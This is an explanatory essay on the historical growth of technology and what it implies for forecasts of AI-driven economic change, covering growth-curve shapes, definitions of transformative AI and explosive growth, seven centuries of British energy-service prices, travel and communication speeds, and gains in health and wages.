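# The historical growth of technology and what it implies for forecasts of rapid change from AI

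## Growth rates, doubling times and what counts as a transformed world

For most of human history, technology changed so slowly that people used the same tools all their lives. For roughly the last two centuries, it has changed fast enough for a person to notice within their lifetime. Economists, historians and people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) start from this contrast but disagree about what it implies for the coming decades.

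Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), an essay by the site's founder Max Roser, puts the whole history of technology on one timeline. It begins with the first stone tools, about 3.4 million years ago. Human ancestors controlled fire 2.4 million years later. Agriculture, writing and the wheel all fall within the last 12,000 years, with several thousand years between one and the next. After 1800 the gaps shrink to decades or less. Many people lived through both the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 and the Moon landing 66 years later.

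The early dates are uncertain. The date for stone tools rests on cut marks on two fossil bones from Ethiopia, and the date for fire rests on burned bone and plant ash in a South African cave, which the researchers who studied it call the earliest secure evidence. A new find could move either date a long way without changing the contrast. A bigger weakness is that there is no common unit for comparing inventions such as the wheel and the smartphone, and whoever draws up the list decides how many recent inventions to include. The timeline is a useful illustration but measures technological growth poorly, so most of the quantitative argument uses income and output instead.

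Roser infers from it that people underestimate how much the world can change within a lifetime, and he expects to live to see technologies that now seem unimaginable. He also infers that AI could speed up the process. Intelligence is the main driver of innovation, he argues, so if machines supply some of it, changes now spread over decades might happen within a year. The inference about lifetimes needs much less support than the one about AI, and with a few definitions we can say how much less.

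### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. An income of $20,000 growing at 2% a year rises by $400 in the first year and $408 in the second, because the second 2% applies to a larger sum. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate. For a yearly rate *g*, written as a fraction, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), which is about 35 years at 2%, 23 years at 3% and 2.6 years at 30%.

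Small differences in annual growth rates become large over a lifetime. At 0.1% a year, income grows by a factor of 1.001^80, or about 1.08, over 80 years. An 80-year-old woman in such an economy is about 8% better off than her family was when she was born, a gain that a bad harvest could easily hide. At 2% a year, income grows by a factor of 1.02^80, or about 4.9, over the same period.

Both cases resemble real history. *From stagnation to sustained growth*, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' (2025) popular account of that year's economics prize, reports that incomes in Sweden and Britain rose and fell with almost no net growth from the early 14th century to the start of the 18th, although the period includes the printing press and Newton's laws of motion. From the early 19th century, many industrial countries grew at almost 2% a year, enough to double income over a working life. One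 of the document's captions puts growth in Sweden and the United Kingdom closer to 1.5%. At that rate, income takes 47 years to double and multiplies by 3.3 over a lifetime, compared with 4.9 at 2%.

### Three shapes a growth curve can take

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time is also constant. An economy that grows 0.1% every year is growing exponentially, even though "exponential" means "very fast" in everyday speech.

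In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets bigger. Suppose something grows at 2% a year when its size is 1, at 4% when its size is 2 and at 8% when its size is 4. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

An S-curve starts slowly, rises quickly and levels off near a limit. The share of households with a telephone has to follow a similar curve because it cannot exceed 100%.

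If *x* is size and *r* is the starting growth rate, exponential growth is d*x*/d*t* = *rx* and the simplest hyperbolic growth is d*x*/d*t* = *rx*². The standard S-curve multiplies the exponential formula by (1 − *x*/*L*), which falls to zero as *x* approaches the limit *L*. The table shows three quantities that start at size 1 and initially grow at 2% a year.

| Years needed to reach size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
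|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 35 | 70 | 105 | 140 |
| Hyperbolic | 25 | 38 | 44 | 47 |
| S-curve with a limit of 10 | 37 | 81 | 163 | never |

The hyperbolic quantity becomes infinite shortly after year 50. No real economy can do that, so anyone who fits such a curve to data has to assume that it stops holding before then. The S-curve reaches its first doubling only two years after the exponential, so an observer with slightly noisy data could not tell at that point which curve the quantity was following.

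### What economists measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Economists use GDP per person as a stand-in for average income. A country of 10 million people that produces $400 billion has a GDP per person of $40,000. Gross world product is the same total for the whole world, adjusted for inflation. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, writes it as the number of people multiplied by average income. If population grows by 1% and income per person by 2%, gross world product grows by about 3%. The familiar figure of about 3% a year is the growth of total world output since 1900, while the familiar figure of about 2% is the growth of income per person in rich countries.

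Output can rise because people work more, because they have more machines, or because they find better ways to use both. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth left after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. A bakery that keeps the same staff and ovens but bakes 5% more bread after changing its method has raised its total factor productivity by 5%. For a whole country, suppose output grows by 3%, labour by 1% and capital by 3%, and labour earns two thirds of national income and capital one third. Subtracting the growth of each input, weighted by its share of income, leaves 3 − 0.67 − 1, or about 1.3 percentage points. Economists usually measure technology by this remainder, but it also includes any errors in the other figures.

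*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) uses an existing definition of a general-purpose technology as one that starts with much room for improvement and ends up in wide use, with many applications and many spillovers. Electricity is the standard example because it made light bulbs, telephones and much else possible. Nuclear weapons don't qualify because, although they permanently changed war and diplomacy, they have few other uses.

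### How large a change would count

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to or more significant than the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most readers took this to mean something smaller than Karnofsky intended, because it reminded them of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. To correct this, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

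By that standard, electricity alone would not qualify. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say the same of electricity and the internal combustion engine. They ask writers to specify whether they mean an irreversible change in one important domain (as with nuclear weapons), a general-purpose technology, or a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. This is sensible advice, but "comparable to the industrial revolution" is still not defined numerically.

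Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product of 30% a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) tightens the definition by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Without that requirement, recovery from a disaster could count as explosive growth. If world output fell from 100 to 60 and then recovered to 80 in a year, it would have grown by 33% that year, but the world would still be poorer than before the disaster.

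Income growing at 2% a year multiplies by about 7.2 in a century, an increase that takes about seven and a half years at 30%. Davidson illustrates a tenfold speed-up with familiar examples. Electrification in Britain and the United States, which ran from about 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone, in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk for a ten-hour charge; by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. The progress from that phone to widespread smartphones would have taken four years. He means these speed-ups as averages, and allows that a field such as fundamental physics might not speed up at all.

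Growth could be far from ordinary and still fall well below the 30% a year that counts as explosive. At 6% a year, a fifth of that rate, income would double every 12 years and grow about a hundredfold over an 80-year life. So even if 30% growth is unlikely, the future may not resemble the past century.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of technology and AI often conflate three claims: that much will change within a lifetime, that the pace of change is rising, and that AI will soon raise it sharply. A person can consistently accept the first claim and reject the other two.

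Steady growth of 2% a year is enough to produce large change within a lifetime, without any acceleration. The relevant evidence is a long record of improvement in what people can buy and how they live, together with some reason to think the improvement will continue. Stagnation would undermine the claim, and the Academy warns that stagnation has been the norm for most of human history. A slowdown alone would not. Davidson gave at least a 25% probability to a world economy that by 2100 doubles only every 50 years or so. Even that pace would triple world output over 80 years, though a growing population would absorb part of the gain. Roser's inference about lifetimes therefore looks safe on this evidence.

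To show that growth is speeding up, one has to compare growth rates across periods rather than the size of the gains, because even constant exponential growth adds more each year than the year before. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, constant growth is a straight line and acceleration is an upward bend. Over ten thousand years the bend is large. The estimates Davidson cites have the world economy taking about 3,000 years to double at the start of that span, a rate of roughly 0.02% a year. But his full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), also puts growth of income per person in the leading economies as constant for 150 years, so whether growth appears to be speeding up depends on where the chart begins. It also depends on ancient figures so uncertain that, as Davidson concedes, growth may have been roughly constant from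 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. Some researchers have still fitted hyperbolic curves to those figures.

Past accelerations in growth make another one conceivable, but they cannot show whether or when AI will cause it. Forecasting that also requires a mechanism, some measure of what AI systems can do, and an estimate of how fast firms and governments will adopt them. To meet Davidson's standard for capability, AI would have to replace human workers in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories.

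AI capability alone would not amount to a transformed world either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study drafted largely by language models and checked by its human authors, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. A high test score is direct evidence about the computer scientist's forecast but only indirect evidence about the economist's.

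Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a debate with no sign of convergence. At one end, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years, or under 0.2% a year. At the other, some researchers think growth of gross world product above 30% a year is plausible. At 30%, the world economy would be nearly 14 times as large after a decade.

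### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is largely about how to read the history of technology, and only secondarily about AI itself. They sort the participants into "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", a looser group who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing. Strong transformationalists treat the change as inevitable, and weak ones treat it as probable. Weak skeptics make their own long-range forecasts and reach different conclusions, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make such forecasts usefully.

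The transformationalist reading is older than computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its best-known modern form. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that a steeper curve then takes over, so the series as a whole keeps growing exponentially. His most persistent critic, the forecaster Theodore Modis, replies that anything subject to competition runs into limits, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an endless exponential. This is the difficulty from the table above, applied to all of human history. Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about when growth will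 level off.

Modis has also misjudged a limit. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population, though he offered the figure as notional. Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92% and still rising. He made this error even though a percentage has a known maximum, which technology as a whole lacks.

Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how long a period a forecaster should consider, and what path technology follows in the long run. They describe three possible answers to the last question. Technology stagnates if obstacles to invention multiply faster than new ideas, and grows steadily if ideas keep pace. If ideas outpace the obstacles, each invention makes the next one easier and growth keeps accelerating. They think none of the three questions can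 be settled by scientific proof, and that the transformationalists bear the heaviest burden of argument.

They treat the question about long-run paths too hastily. They present exponential growth and steady growth as rival futures, but by economists' definitions, an economy growing steadily at 2% is growing exponentially. The camps disagree about whether the growth rate will rise, which people can check against recorded rates. Their argument is stronger on the choice of time frame. Growth has sped up enormously over the last ten thousand years, but its rate has barely changed in the richest countries over the last 150, so a forecast depends on which period the forecaster takes as a guide. Better data would make both records more precise but wouldn't show which one the future will resemble.

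## The price and speed of light, heat, transport and communication since 1300

The claim that much changes within a lifetime depends on what people can buy, and British account books let economists follow some purchases over 700 years. Energy services are the light, warmth, mechanical power and transport that people get from candles, coal or petrol. They are especially useful for long comparisons because a unit of light in 1300 is physically the same as one in 2000, whereas a medieval cart and a modern van have little in common. After about 1750 energy services became far cheaper, though at very different rates and with long pauses.

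### From the price of fuel to the price of heat

Households buy coal to warm a room, and the warmth they get from a tonne of it depends on the fireplace. To find the price of heat, economists divide the price of the fuel by the efficiency of the equipment, which is the share of the fuel's energy that reaches the user in useful form.

In eighteenth-century Britain, a tonne of coal cost £145 in the money of the year 2000, and a fireplace turned about 10% of the coal's energy into useful heat, according to *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2005). A household therefore had to buy ten tonnes of coal, for £1,450, to get one tonne's worth of useful heat. By the 1950s, coal cost £100 a tonne and fireplaces were nearly 30% efficient, according to *Divergences in Long Run Trends in the Prices of Energy* (Fouquet, 2011), so the same heat cost about a quarter as much.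 The price of coal alone fell by less than a third, so most of the saving came from more efficient fireplaces.

To estimate a national price, Fouquet collects fuel prices from the records of colleges, hospitals and the navy, and for later periods from government statistics. In any one year some households burned wood in open hearths while others burned coal, so he also estimates each technology's share of the market and weights the average price by those shares. He then adjusts for inflation using an index of consumer prices. Each step can introduce errors. The early records come mostly from institutions in the south of England, and there are no prices for families who gathered their own firewood.

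### Seven centuries of British prices

The table gives Fouquet and Pearson's 2005 estimates in year-2000 money. The larger prices for light are rounded, and passenger travel is shown as an index. The lumen measures how much light a source gives off. A 100-watt filament bulb gives off about 1,600 lumens and takes 26 days to produce a million lumen-hours, while a wax candle, at about 13 lumens, would take nearly nine years.

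| | 1300 | 1500 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 | 1900 | 1950 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (£ per tonne of coal equivalent) | 1,250 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,400 | 700 | 500 | 460 | 380 | 130 |
| Power (pence per kilowatt-hour) | – | – | – | 140 | 35 | 35 | 20 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Passenger travel (1700 = 100) | – | – | 100 | 75 | 25 | 5 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Light (£ per million lumen-hours) | 19,900 | 11,100 | 13,100 | 13,700 | 6,600 | 1,200 | 280 | 10 | 1.7 |

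Heat cost about as much in 1700 as in 1300. The average efficiency of heating fell from 13.5% in 1500 to 11% in 1750, as households replaced open hearths with fireplaces and chimneys. Chimneys wasted heat but carried away the smoke, which made it bearable to burn coal indoors. Coal cost about half as much as wood.

Governments could also push prices up. Freight became more expensive in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries because heavier wagons damaged the roads and Henry VIII had broken up the church institutions that maintained them. It became cheaper again once turnpikes, which were private toll roads, spread. The price of light rose by nearly half between 1700 and the mid-1740s, a period in which Parliament began taxing candles.

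After 1750 all four services became much cheaper, but power cost the same in 1850 as in 1800. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, steam engines converted energy into motion less efficiently than horses, but were cheaper because coal cost about a twentieth as much as fodder. Between 1850 and 1900 steam engines tripled in efficiency, and the price of steam power fell by three-quarters. The price of heating rose by about half between 1950 and 1970 as the British moved from coal to cleaner gas and electricity, a change that the Clean Air Act of 1956 encouraged.

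Light changed the most. *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006), also by Fouquet and Pearson, puts its price in 2000 at less than 1/3,000 of the price in 1800, while GDP per person rose 15-fold. On average, the price of light fell by about 4% a year, halving every 17 years, while GDP per person grew by about 1.4% a year, doubling every 51 years. At those rates, light becomes about 25 times cheaper over an 80-year life, and GDP per person triples.

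The price of light fell at an uneven rate. In the table, it fell by about 3% a year in the nineteenth century, by more than 6% a year between 1900 and 1950, when electricity replaced gas, and by 3.5% a year over the next 50 years. It has barely changed since 2000. Fouquet's 2011 paper gives a price of £2 per million lumen-hours for 2000, and Our World in Data's *Light at Night* gives £2.15 for 2023, also in 2000 prices. The two figures come from different versions of the series, and British electricity was unusually expensive in 2023. Even so, the price did not keep falling at its earlier rate over those two decades, although LED lamps spread through British homes.

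### Later revisions and one series that cannot be right

Fouquet revised these estimates in 2011, and some changed a great deal. The next table shows how far prices fell between 1700 and 2000 in the revised estimates, and gives the fall in the price of the service as a yearly rate.

| | Fuel: fall by a factor of | Service: fall by a factor of | Service: fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 1.1 | 5.1 | 0.5% |
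| Power | 12.5 | 16.1 | 0.9% |
| Freight transport | 3.0 | 20.1 | 1.0% |
| Passenger transport | 2.9 | 11.7 | 0.8% |
| Light | 9.0 | 5,830 | 2.8% |
| Average | 3.7 | 37.4 | 1.2% |

Passenger travel has become 200 times cheaper since 1700 according to the earlier figures, but about 12 times cheaper according to the figures used here. The estimated fall in the price of heating shrank from nearly 10-fold to 5-fold. The estimate for light changed proportionally much less, from about 7,700-fold to 5,830-fold.

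Estimates of how much people consumed are no firmer. Fouquet and Pearson had put the rise in Britain's total use of light between 1800 and 2000 at 25,000-fold, but raised it to 40,000-fold in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012). For passenger travel, the 2005 paper implies an increase of about 1,200-fold since the early eighteenth century, whereas Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom*, which uses Fouquet's later data, gives 48,000-fold for travel on land between 1700 and 2010. Fouquet and Pearson advise readers to rely only on orders of magnitude. The lighting estimates agree to that extent, but for passenger travel even the order of magnitude is in doubt.

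The 2005 series for the efficiency of transport contains an error. According to the series, the energy in a tonne of oil carried one passenger 36 kilometres in 1900 and 11,700 kilometres in 1950. A tonne of oil holds as much energy as about 1.4 tonnes of coal, so the 1900 figure implies that each passenger needed 40 kilograms of coal per kilometre. A train with 100 passengers would have burned four tonnes of coal per kilometre, but real locomotives burned roughly ten kilograms.

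The paper's transport prices are also inconsistent with its efficiency figures. Dividing its fuel price for 1900 by its efficiency for that year gives a fuel cost of £1.39 per passenger-kilometre. The paper gives a fare of 0.38 pence, but the unit should probably be pounds, since at the stated rate for 2000 a 630-kilometre trip from London to Edinburgh would have cost 63 pence. Even at 38 pence a kilometre, the fuel would have cost more than three times the fare. For heat and light, the same calculation gives results close to the published prices in nearly every year. The paper's claim that transport became 2,000 times more efficient in two centuries should therefore be disregarded, although transport certainly became much cheaper.

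### Nordhaus and the price of light in hours of work

In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, the economist William Nordhaus (1994) used light to test the statistics economists use to measure growth. Light suits this test because it has stayed the same while the means of producing it changed completely, whereas most of what people buy today either did not exist in 1800 or has changed too much to compare. Nordhaus estimated the efficiency of light sources back to Babylonian times and used these estimates to calculate what people paid for the light itself, which he calls its "true" price.

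HumanProgress, a website of the Cato Institute think tank, reproduces many of his figures. An open fire gives about 0.002 lumens per watt, a sesame-oil lamp 0.06, a whale-wax candle 0.1 and an early gas lamp 0.25. The electric filament bulb reached 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 and 14 by 1990. A compact fluorescent lamp gave 68 in 1992, about 29,000 times as much as the fire.

Nordhaus also expressed the price in hours of work. A thousand lumen-hours is the light one wax candle gives in 77 hours. People who depended on wood fires worked about 58 hours for that much light, mostly gathering fuel. In 1800 it took 5.4 hours, in 1900 about 13 minutes, and in 1992 less than half a second.

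Measuring the price of light in hours of work avoids a possible error in measuring it in pounds. Fouquet and Pearson divide by a general price index to remove inflation, so if the index overstates inflation, they will overstate how far the price of light fell. Nordhaus divides the price of light by the wage instead. His measure therefore combines cheaper light with higher pay, and the two approaches can be compared by multiplying the fall in price by the rise in income. If light becomes 3,000 times cheaper and income rises 15-fold, an hour's work should buy 45,000 times as much light, which matches the factor from Nordhaus's figures for 1800 and 1992.

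The match is so exact partly by luck, since income per person isn't the same as wages and the two studies cover different years. The studies also aren't independent, because Fouquet and Pearson took their lamp efficiencies from Nordhaus. His figure for 1992 is generous because he based it on a fluorescent lamp, when most homes still used filament bulbs that needed nearly five times as much electricity for the same light.

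### Why price indexes miss most of the gain

A price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods, so it runs into problems when people replace one good with another. When households switch from gas to electricity, for example, statisticians usually start tracking the price of electricity and join the new series to the old one at the point of the switch. This method treats the switch itself as making nobody better off.

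In Britain around 1930, electricity cost five times as much as gas per unit of energy, but an electric lamp produced ten times as much light from each unit, so electric light cost half as much as gaslight. A statistician who joined the price series for gaslight and electric light would miss this difference and record no change in price.

Much of the progress in lighting came from switching from one technology to another. According to Our World in Data, the efficiency of candles rose from 28 to 80 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour between 1700 and 1900, and that of gas lamps from 68 to 880 between 1800 and 1950. Electric lamps then reached the thousands. Nordhaus found that conventional indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century.

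### How far light can stand for the economy

Nordhaus concludes that official figures may have significantly understated the growth of wages and output since the Industrial Revolution. It is hard to tell how large the understatement is from light alone. For light, an error of 900-fold to 1,600-fold over about 190 years comes to between 3.6% and 3.9% a year. But light is a small part of household spending. If its share is 1%, correcting the error adds less than 0.04 percentage points to yearly growth in real income. The total correction would be large only if the official prices of many other goods had the same flaw.

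Fouquet's figures allow a partial test, because the gap between the fall in a service's price and the fall in its fuel's price shows how much someone would miss by following fuel prices alone. For light the gap is about 650-fold, or 2.2% a year over three centuries. For heating it is 4.6-fold, or 0.5% a year, and for power it is less than 0.1% a year. The average for all energy services is about 10-fold, or 0.8% a year. Fuel prices therefore understate the fall in service prices generally, as Fouquet argues, but light is by far the most extreme case. Light even raises the average fall in service prices to 37-fold, well above the fall for any other service.

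Energy services are a favourable sample of technical progress because engineers can keep improving lamps and engines, while a haircut or a lesson takes about as long as it did in 1800. Nordhaus's study makes it likely that living standards rose faster than the official figures indicate, but it does not show by how much.

It also doesn't support the idea that growth is speeding up. If statisticians understate growth by the same amount every year, true growth is higher than measured growth but just as steady. To show a hidden acceleration, economists would need evidence that the error has grown, but the price of light fell more slowly after 1950 than in the half-century before.

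### Travel speed

Journey times, unlike prices, can be compared across centuries without correcting for inflation. In 1754 a stagecoach company offered to take passengers from London to Edinburgh in ten days in summer. By the 1830s, before any railway joined the two cities, better roads and frequent changes of horses had cut the mail coach's journey to under two days. Trains took about 12 hours around 1850 and eight and a half by the late 1880s. They now take about four and a half.

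Cars added convenience more than speed. A Ford Model T of 1908 could reach about 70 kilometres an hour, slower than the express trains of its day, but its owner could leave at any time and drive from door to door. The speed limit on British motorways, 70 miles (113 kilometres) an hour, has not risen since 1965.

Crossings from Britain to New York got faster for a long time, then abruptly stopped getting faster. The times are typical, except those for named ships, which are close to each ship's best.

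| Date | Means of travel | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1820s | Sailing packet | about 5 weeks |
| 1838 | Steamship *Great Western* | 15 days |
| 1909 | Liner *Mauretania* | 4.5 days |
| 1952 | Liner *United States* | 3.5 days |
| About 1960 | Jet airliner | about 8 hours |
| 1977 to 2003 | Concorde | 3.5 hours |
| 2026 | Jet airliner | about 8 hours |

A mail coach of 1830 averaged about 15 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 707, which began crossing the Atlantic in 1958, cruised at about 900. That is a 60-fold increase in 128 years, or 3.2% a year. Airliners still cruise at about 900 kilometres an hour, although a forecaster in 1958 who extended the trend to 2026 would have predicted nearly 8,000.

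Faster passenger flight is physically possible. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, but it burned far more fuel per passenger than slower aircraft, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over land. Airlines worked instead on carrying people more cheaply, and a chart of top speeds would not show that progress.

American energy use per person levelled off at around the same time. It peaked in the 1970s and has since fallen by roughly a fifth, while real income per person has more than doubled. This measure would have badly misled Henry Adams, who based his law of acceleration on coal extraction. More expensive oil, more efficient equipment and the move of heavy industry abroad all contributed to the plateau. Energy services can keep growing even when energy use does not. A household that replaces a filament bulb with an LED, for example, gets the same light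 from a fraction of the electricity. The plateau counts against forecasts that assume everyone will go on using more energy, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast technology is improving.

### Communication

Until the telegraph, most news travelled no faster than the ship, horse or train that carried it. Yrjö Kaukiainen's *Shrinking the World* (2001) measured its speed between 1820 and 1870 by comparing the dates on which reports left foreign ports with the dates on which London's shipping press printed them. Around 1820, news took about a month to arrive from New York and nearly five months from Bombay. Steamships, railways and the overland route through Egypt had cut these times to about two weeks and less than a month by 1860, before either city had a lasting telegraph link with London.

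By 1870 the telegraph had cut both delays to a few days at most. Whether it was a revolution or the last step in a long improvement depends on whether the gain is measured in time saved or as a proportion of the earlier delay. Faster mail saved merchants trading with Bombay about four months and the telegraph saved them less than one month, but the telegraph cut the delay by a much larger proportion.

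The prices of transatlantic telegrams and telephone calls both fell faster than the price of light did over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. When the first lasting Atlantic cable opened in 1866, a message of up to 20 words cost £20, more than many workers earned in three months. By 1888 the price was a shilling a word, a 20-fold fall in 22 years, or about 13% a year. In 1990 prices, a three-minute call between New York and London cost about $245 in 1930, $46 in 1960 and $3 in 1990, an average fall of about 7% a year.

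The capacity of transatlantic cables grew even faster. The 1866 cable carried about eight words a minute, or roughly four bits (binary digits) a second. The Marea cable, which Microsoft, Facebook and a partner completed between Virginia and Spain in 2017, was designed to carry 160 trillion bits a second. Capacity therefore grew by about 23% a year over those 151 years.

Signal delay, by contrast, can fall little further. Light in a glass fibre crosses the Atlantic in about 0.03 seconds, and a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum would save only a third of that. Delay levelled off while cost and capacity continued to improve, so the same technology can appear to stagnate or to improve rapidly, depending on the measure used.

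### What prices leave out

Price series understate how much life changed. They can only track a service from the time people could first buy it. In 1800 nobody could buy a telephone call or a flight to New York at any price, so the first recorded prices for these services have no earlier price to compare with. A record of cheaper candlelight also leaves out what people did with brighter evenings.

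They can also overstate it, because they leave out damage that buyers do not pay for. Fouquet reports an estimate that by the end of the nineteenth century, coal smoke in British cities did harm equal to 17.5% of GDP. Average prices also hide differences in access. Many households could not afford the pipes for gas lighting until the 1890s, when companies introduced coin-operated meters, about 70 years after gas reached the larger towns. A later survey, *A historical perspective on energy innovation* (Fouquet, 2026), finds that consumers gained substantially from new energy technologies, but over decades, and that the rich gained far more than the less affluent.

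Fouquet and Pearson warn against relying too much on past trends to forecast energy use far ahead. New technologies and fuels may appear, cheaper services may lead people to use more of them, and demand may reach saturation. In their 2012 paper, they discuss a 2010 projection by Tsao and colleagues that the world's use of light could grow tenfold by 2030. In related work, Tsao assumed that a 10% fall in price always raises consumption by 10%. Fouquet and Pearson found that the response in Britain varied greatly over time. It was strongest in the second half of the nineteenth century, when a 10% fall in price raised the use of light by about 17% and a 10% rise in income raised it by about 35%. Both responses weakened rapidly in the twentieth century.

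Falling prices also matter less as a service becomes cheap. When a family spends 10% of its income on light, halving the price frees 5% for other things. Once the family spends only 1% on light, it can save at most 1%, even if light becomes free.

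## Health, wages and household life across two centuries

Records of deaths, pay, poverty and housework are a more direct measure of how people lived than the price of light or the speed of travel. By most of these measures, life changed enormously after 1800, though the change often came decades after the technology.

### Longer lives

Life expectancy at birth is the average age newborns would reach if death rates at every age stayed at the level of their birth year. Global life expectancy was at most 30 years in 1800, according to Riley (2015, *Introduction*). Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* gives 32 years for 1900 and 73 for 2023. The world therefore gained only a few years of life expectancy in the nineteenth century, when railways and the telegraph spread, and about 41 years between 1900 and 2023.

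Recent life expectancy figures are reliable. The Global Burden of Disease study separately estimated global life expectancy in 2023 at 76.3 years for women and 71.5 for men, or about 74 on average (Daily Sabah, *Global life expectancy returns to pre-Covid levels, new research shows*, 2025). The early figures are much less reliable, because few countries outside the rich world kept complete death registers before 1950. Our World in Data considers its country estimates for 1800 too uncertain to show on a map, and says only that they are considerably below 40 years.

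Life expectancy was only 30 mainly because so many children died, not because most adults died at 30. Roser (2023), in *Mortality in the past*, estimates that a newborn's chance of surviving childhood has risen from 50% to 96%. According to Our World in Data (2018), more than a third of children in 1800 died before they were five, and in some countries perhaps half did.

The true historical rates were probably higher. Volk and Atkinson, who gathered most of the studies behind these estimates, warn that many child deaths were never written down and that children's remains are often missing from burial sites. Birth rates offer a rough check, since women had many more than four children on average, yet populations barely grew, so a large share of those children must have died before becoming parents. Even in nineteenth-century Sweden, where Our World in Data puts child mortality at about one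 in four, a couple with four children had roughly a two-in-three chance of losing at least one.

Adults also came to live longer. In France, a ten-year-old could expect to live to 57 in 1816 and to 84 in 2023 (Our World in Data, 2025). For a 65-year-old, the expected age at death rose from 76 to 87.

### Why incomes stood still while technology improved

Ploughs, mills, ships and books improved between the Middle Ages and 1700, but the ordinary person was hardly better off. The English clergyman Thomas Malthus published the standard explanation in 1798.

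Suppose the farmers in a village adopt a better plough. The harvest grows and every family eats more. Better-fed couples marry earlier and have more children, and fewer of those children die, so the population rises. Because the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker adds less grain than the one before, and income per person falls until births and deaths balance again. The village ends up with more people, who are about as poor as their grandparents were.

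A simple formula shows how much population growth it takes to cancel the income gain from an invention. Output equals *A* × √(land × people), where *A* is the level of technology, so income per person is *A* × √(land ÷ people). If *A* rises by 10%, income returns to its old level once the population has grown by 21%, since 1.1² is 1.21. At 0.5% a year, that takes 38 years, so the next generation can lose the gain. For incomes to keep rising despite that rate of population growth, technology would have to improve by more than 0.25% every year, far faster than it did before industrialization.

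The Black Death tested the theory in reverse, cutting England's population from nearly five million in 1348 to about half that within a few years without destroying any land or tools. By the middle of the fifteenth century, a labourer's daily wage bought roughly twice as much as before the plague. Labourers lost most of this gain as the population recovered, reaching about four million by 1600.

Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, describes a similar pattern over a longer period. The little evidence from before 1700 suggests that technology and income were rising slowly while health and nutrition were not clearly improving. Karnofsky guesses that quality of life fell when people took up farming.

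Malthus published his theory just as it stopped fitting Britain. The country's population doubled between 1801 and 1851, but output grew even faster, so wages did not collapse. Birth rates then fell in the demographic transition, which follows rising incomes and falling mortality. British women had nearly five children each in the 1870s and about two by the 1930s. From then on, higher output mostly raised incomes rather than population.

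### Pay and poverty after 1780

Escaping the Malthusian trap did not immediately make workers much richer. In 1845, Friedrich Engels concluded that industry had impoverished the factory workers of Manchester. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period of slow wage growth "Engels' pause" in a 2009 paper. By his figures, British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Over the whole period, output per worker grew by a factor of 2.8 and real wages by a factor of 2.5, so pay had nearly caught up by 1900.

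Allen's explanation is that the new machines made capital scarce and valuable. Profits grew as a share of national income, and the owners of capital reinvested much of them. Once enough factories and railways existed, employers had to compete harder for workers, and wages rose.

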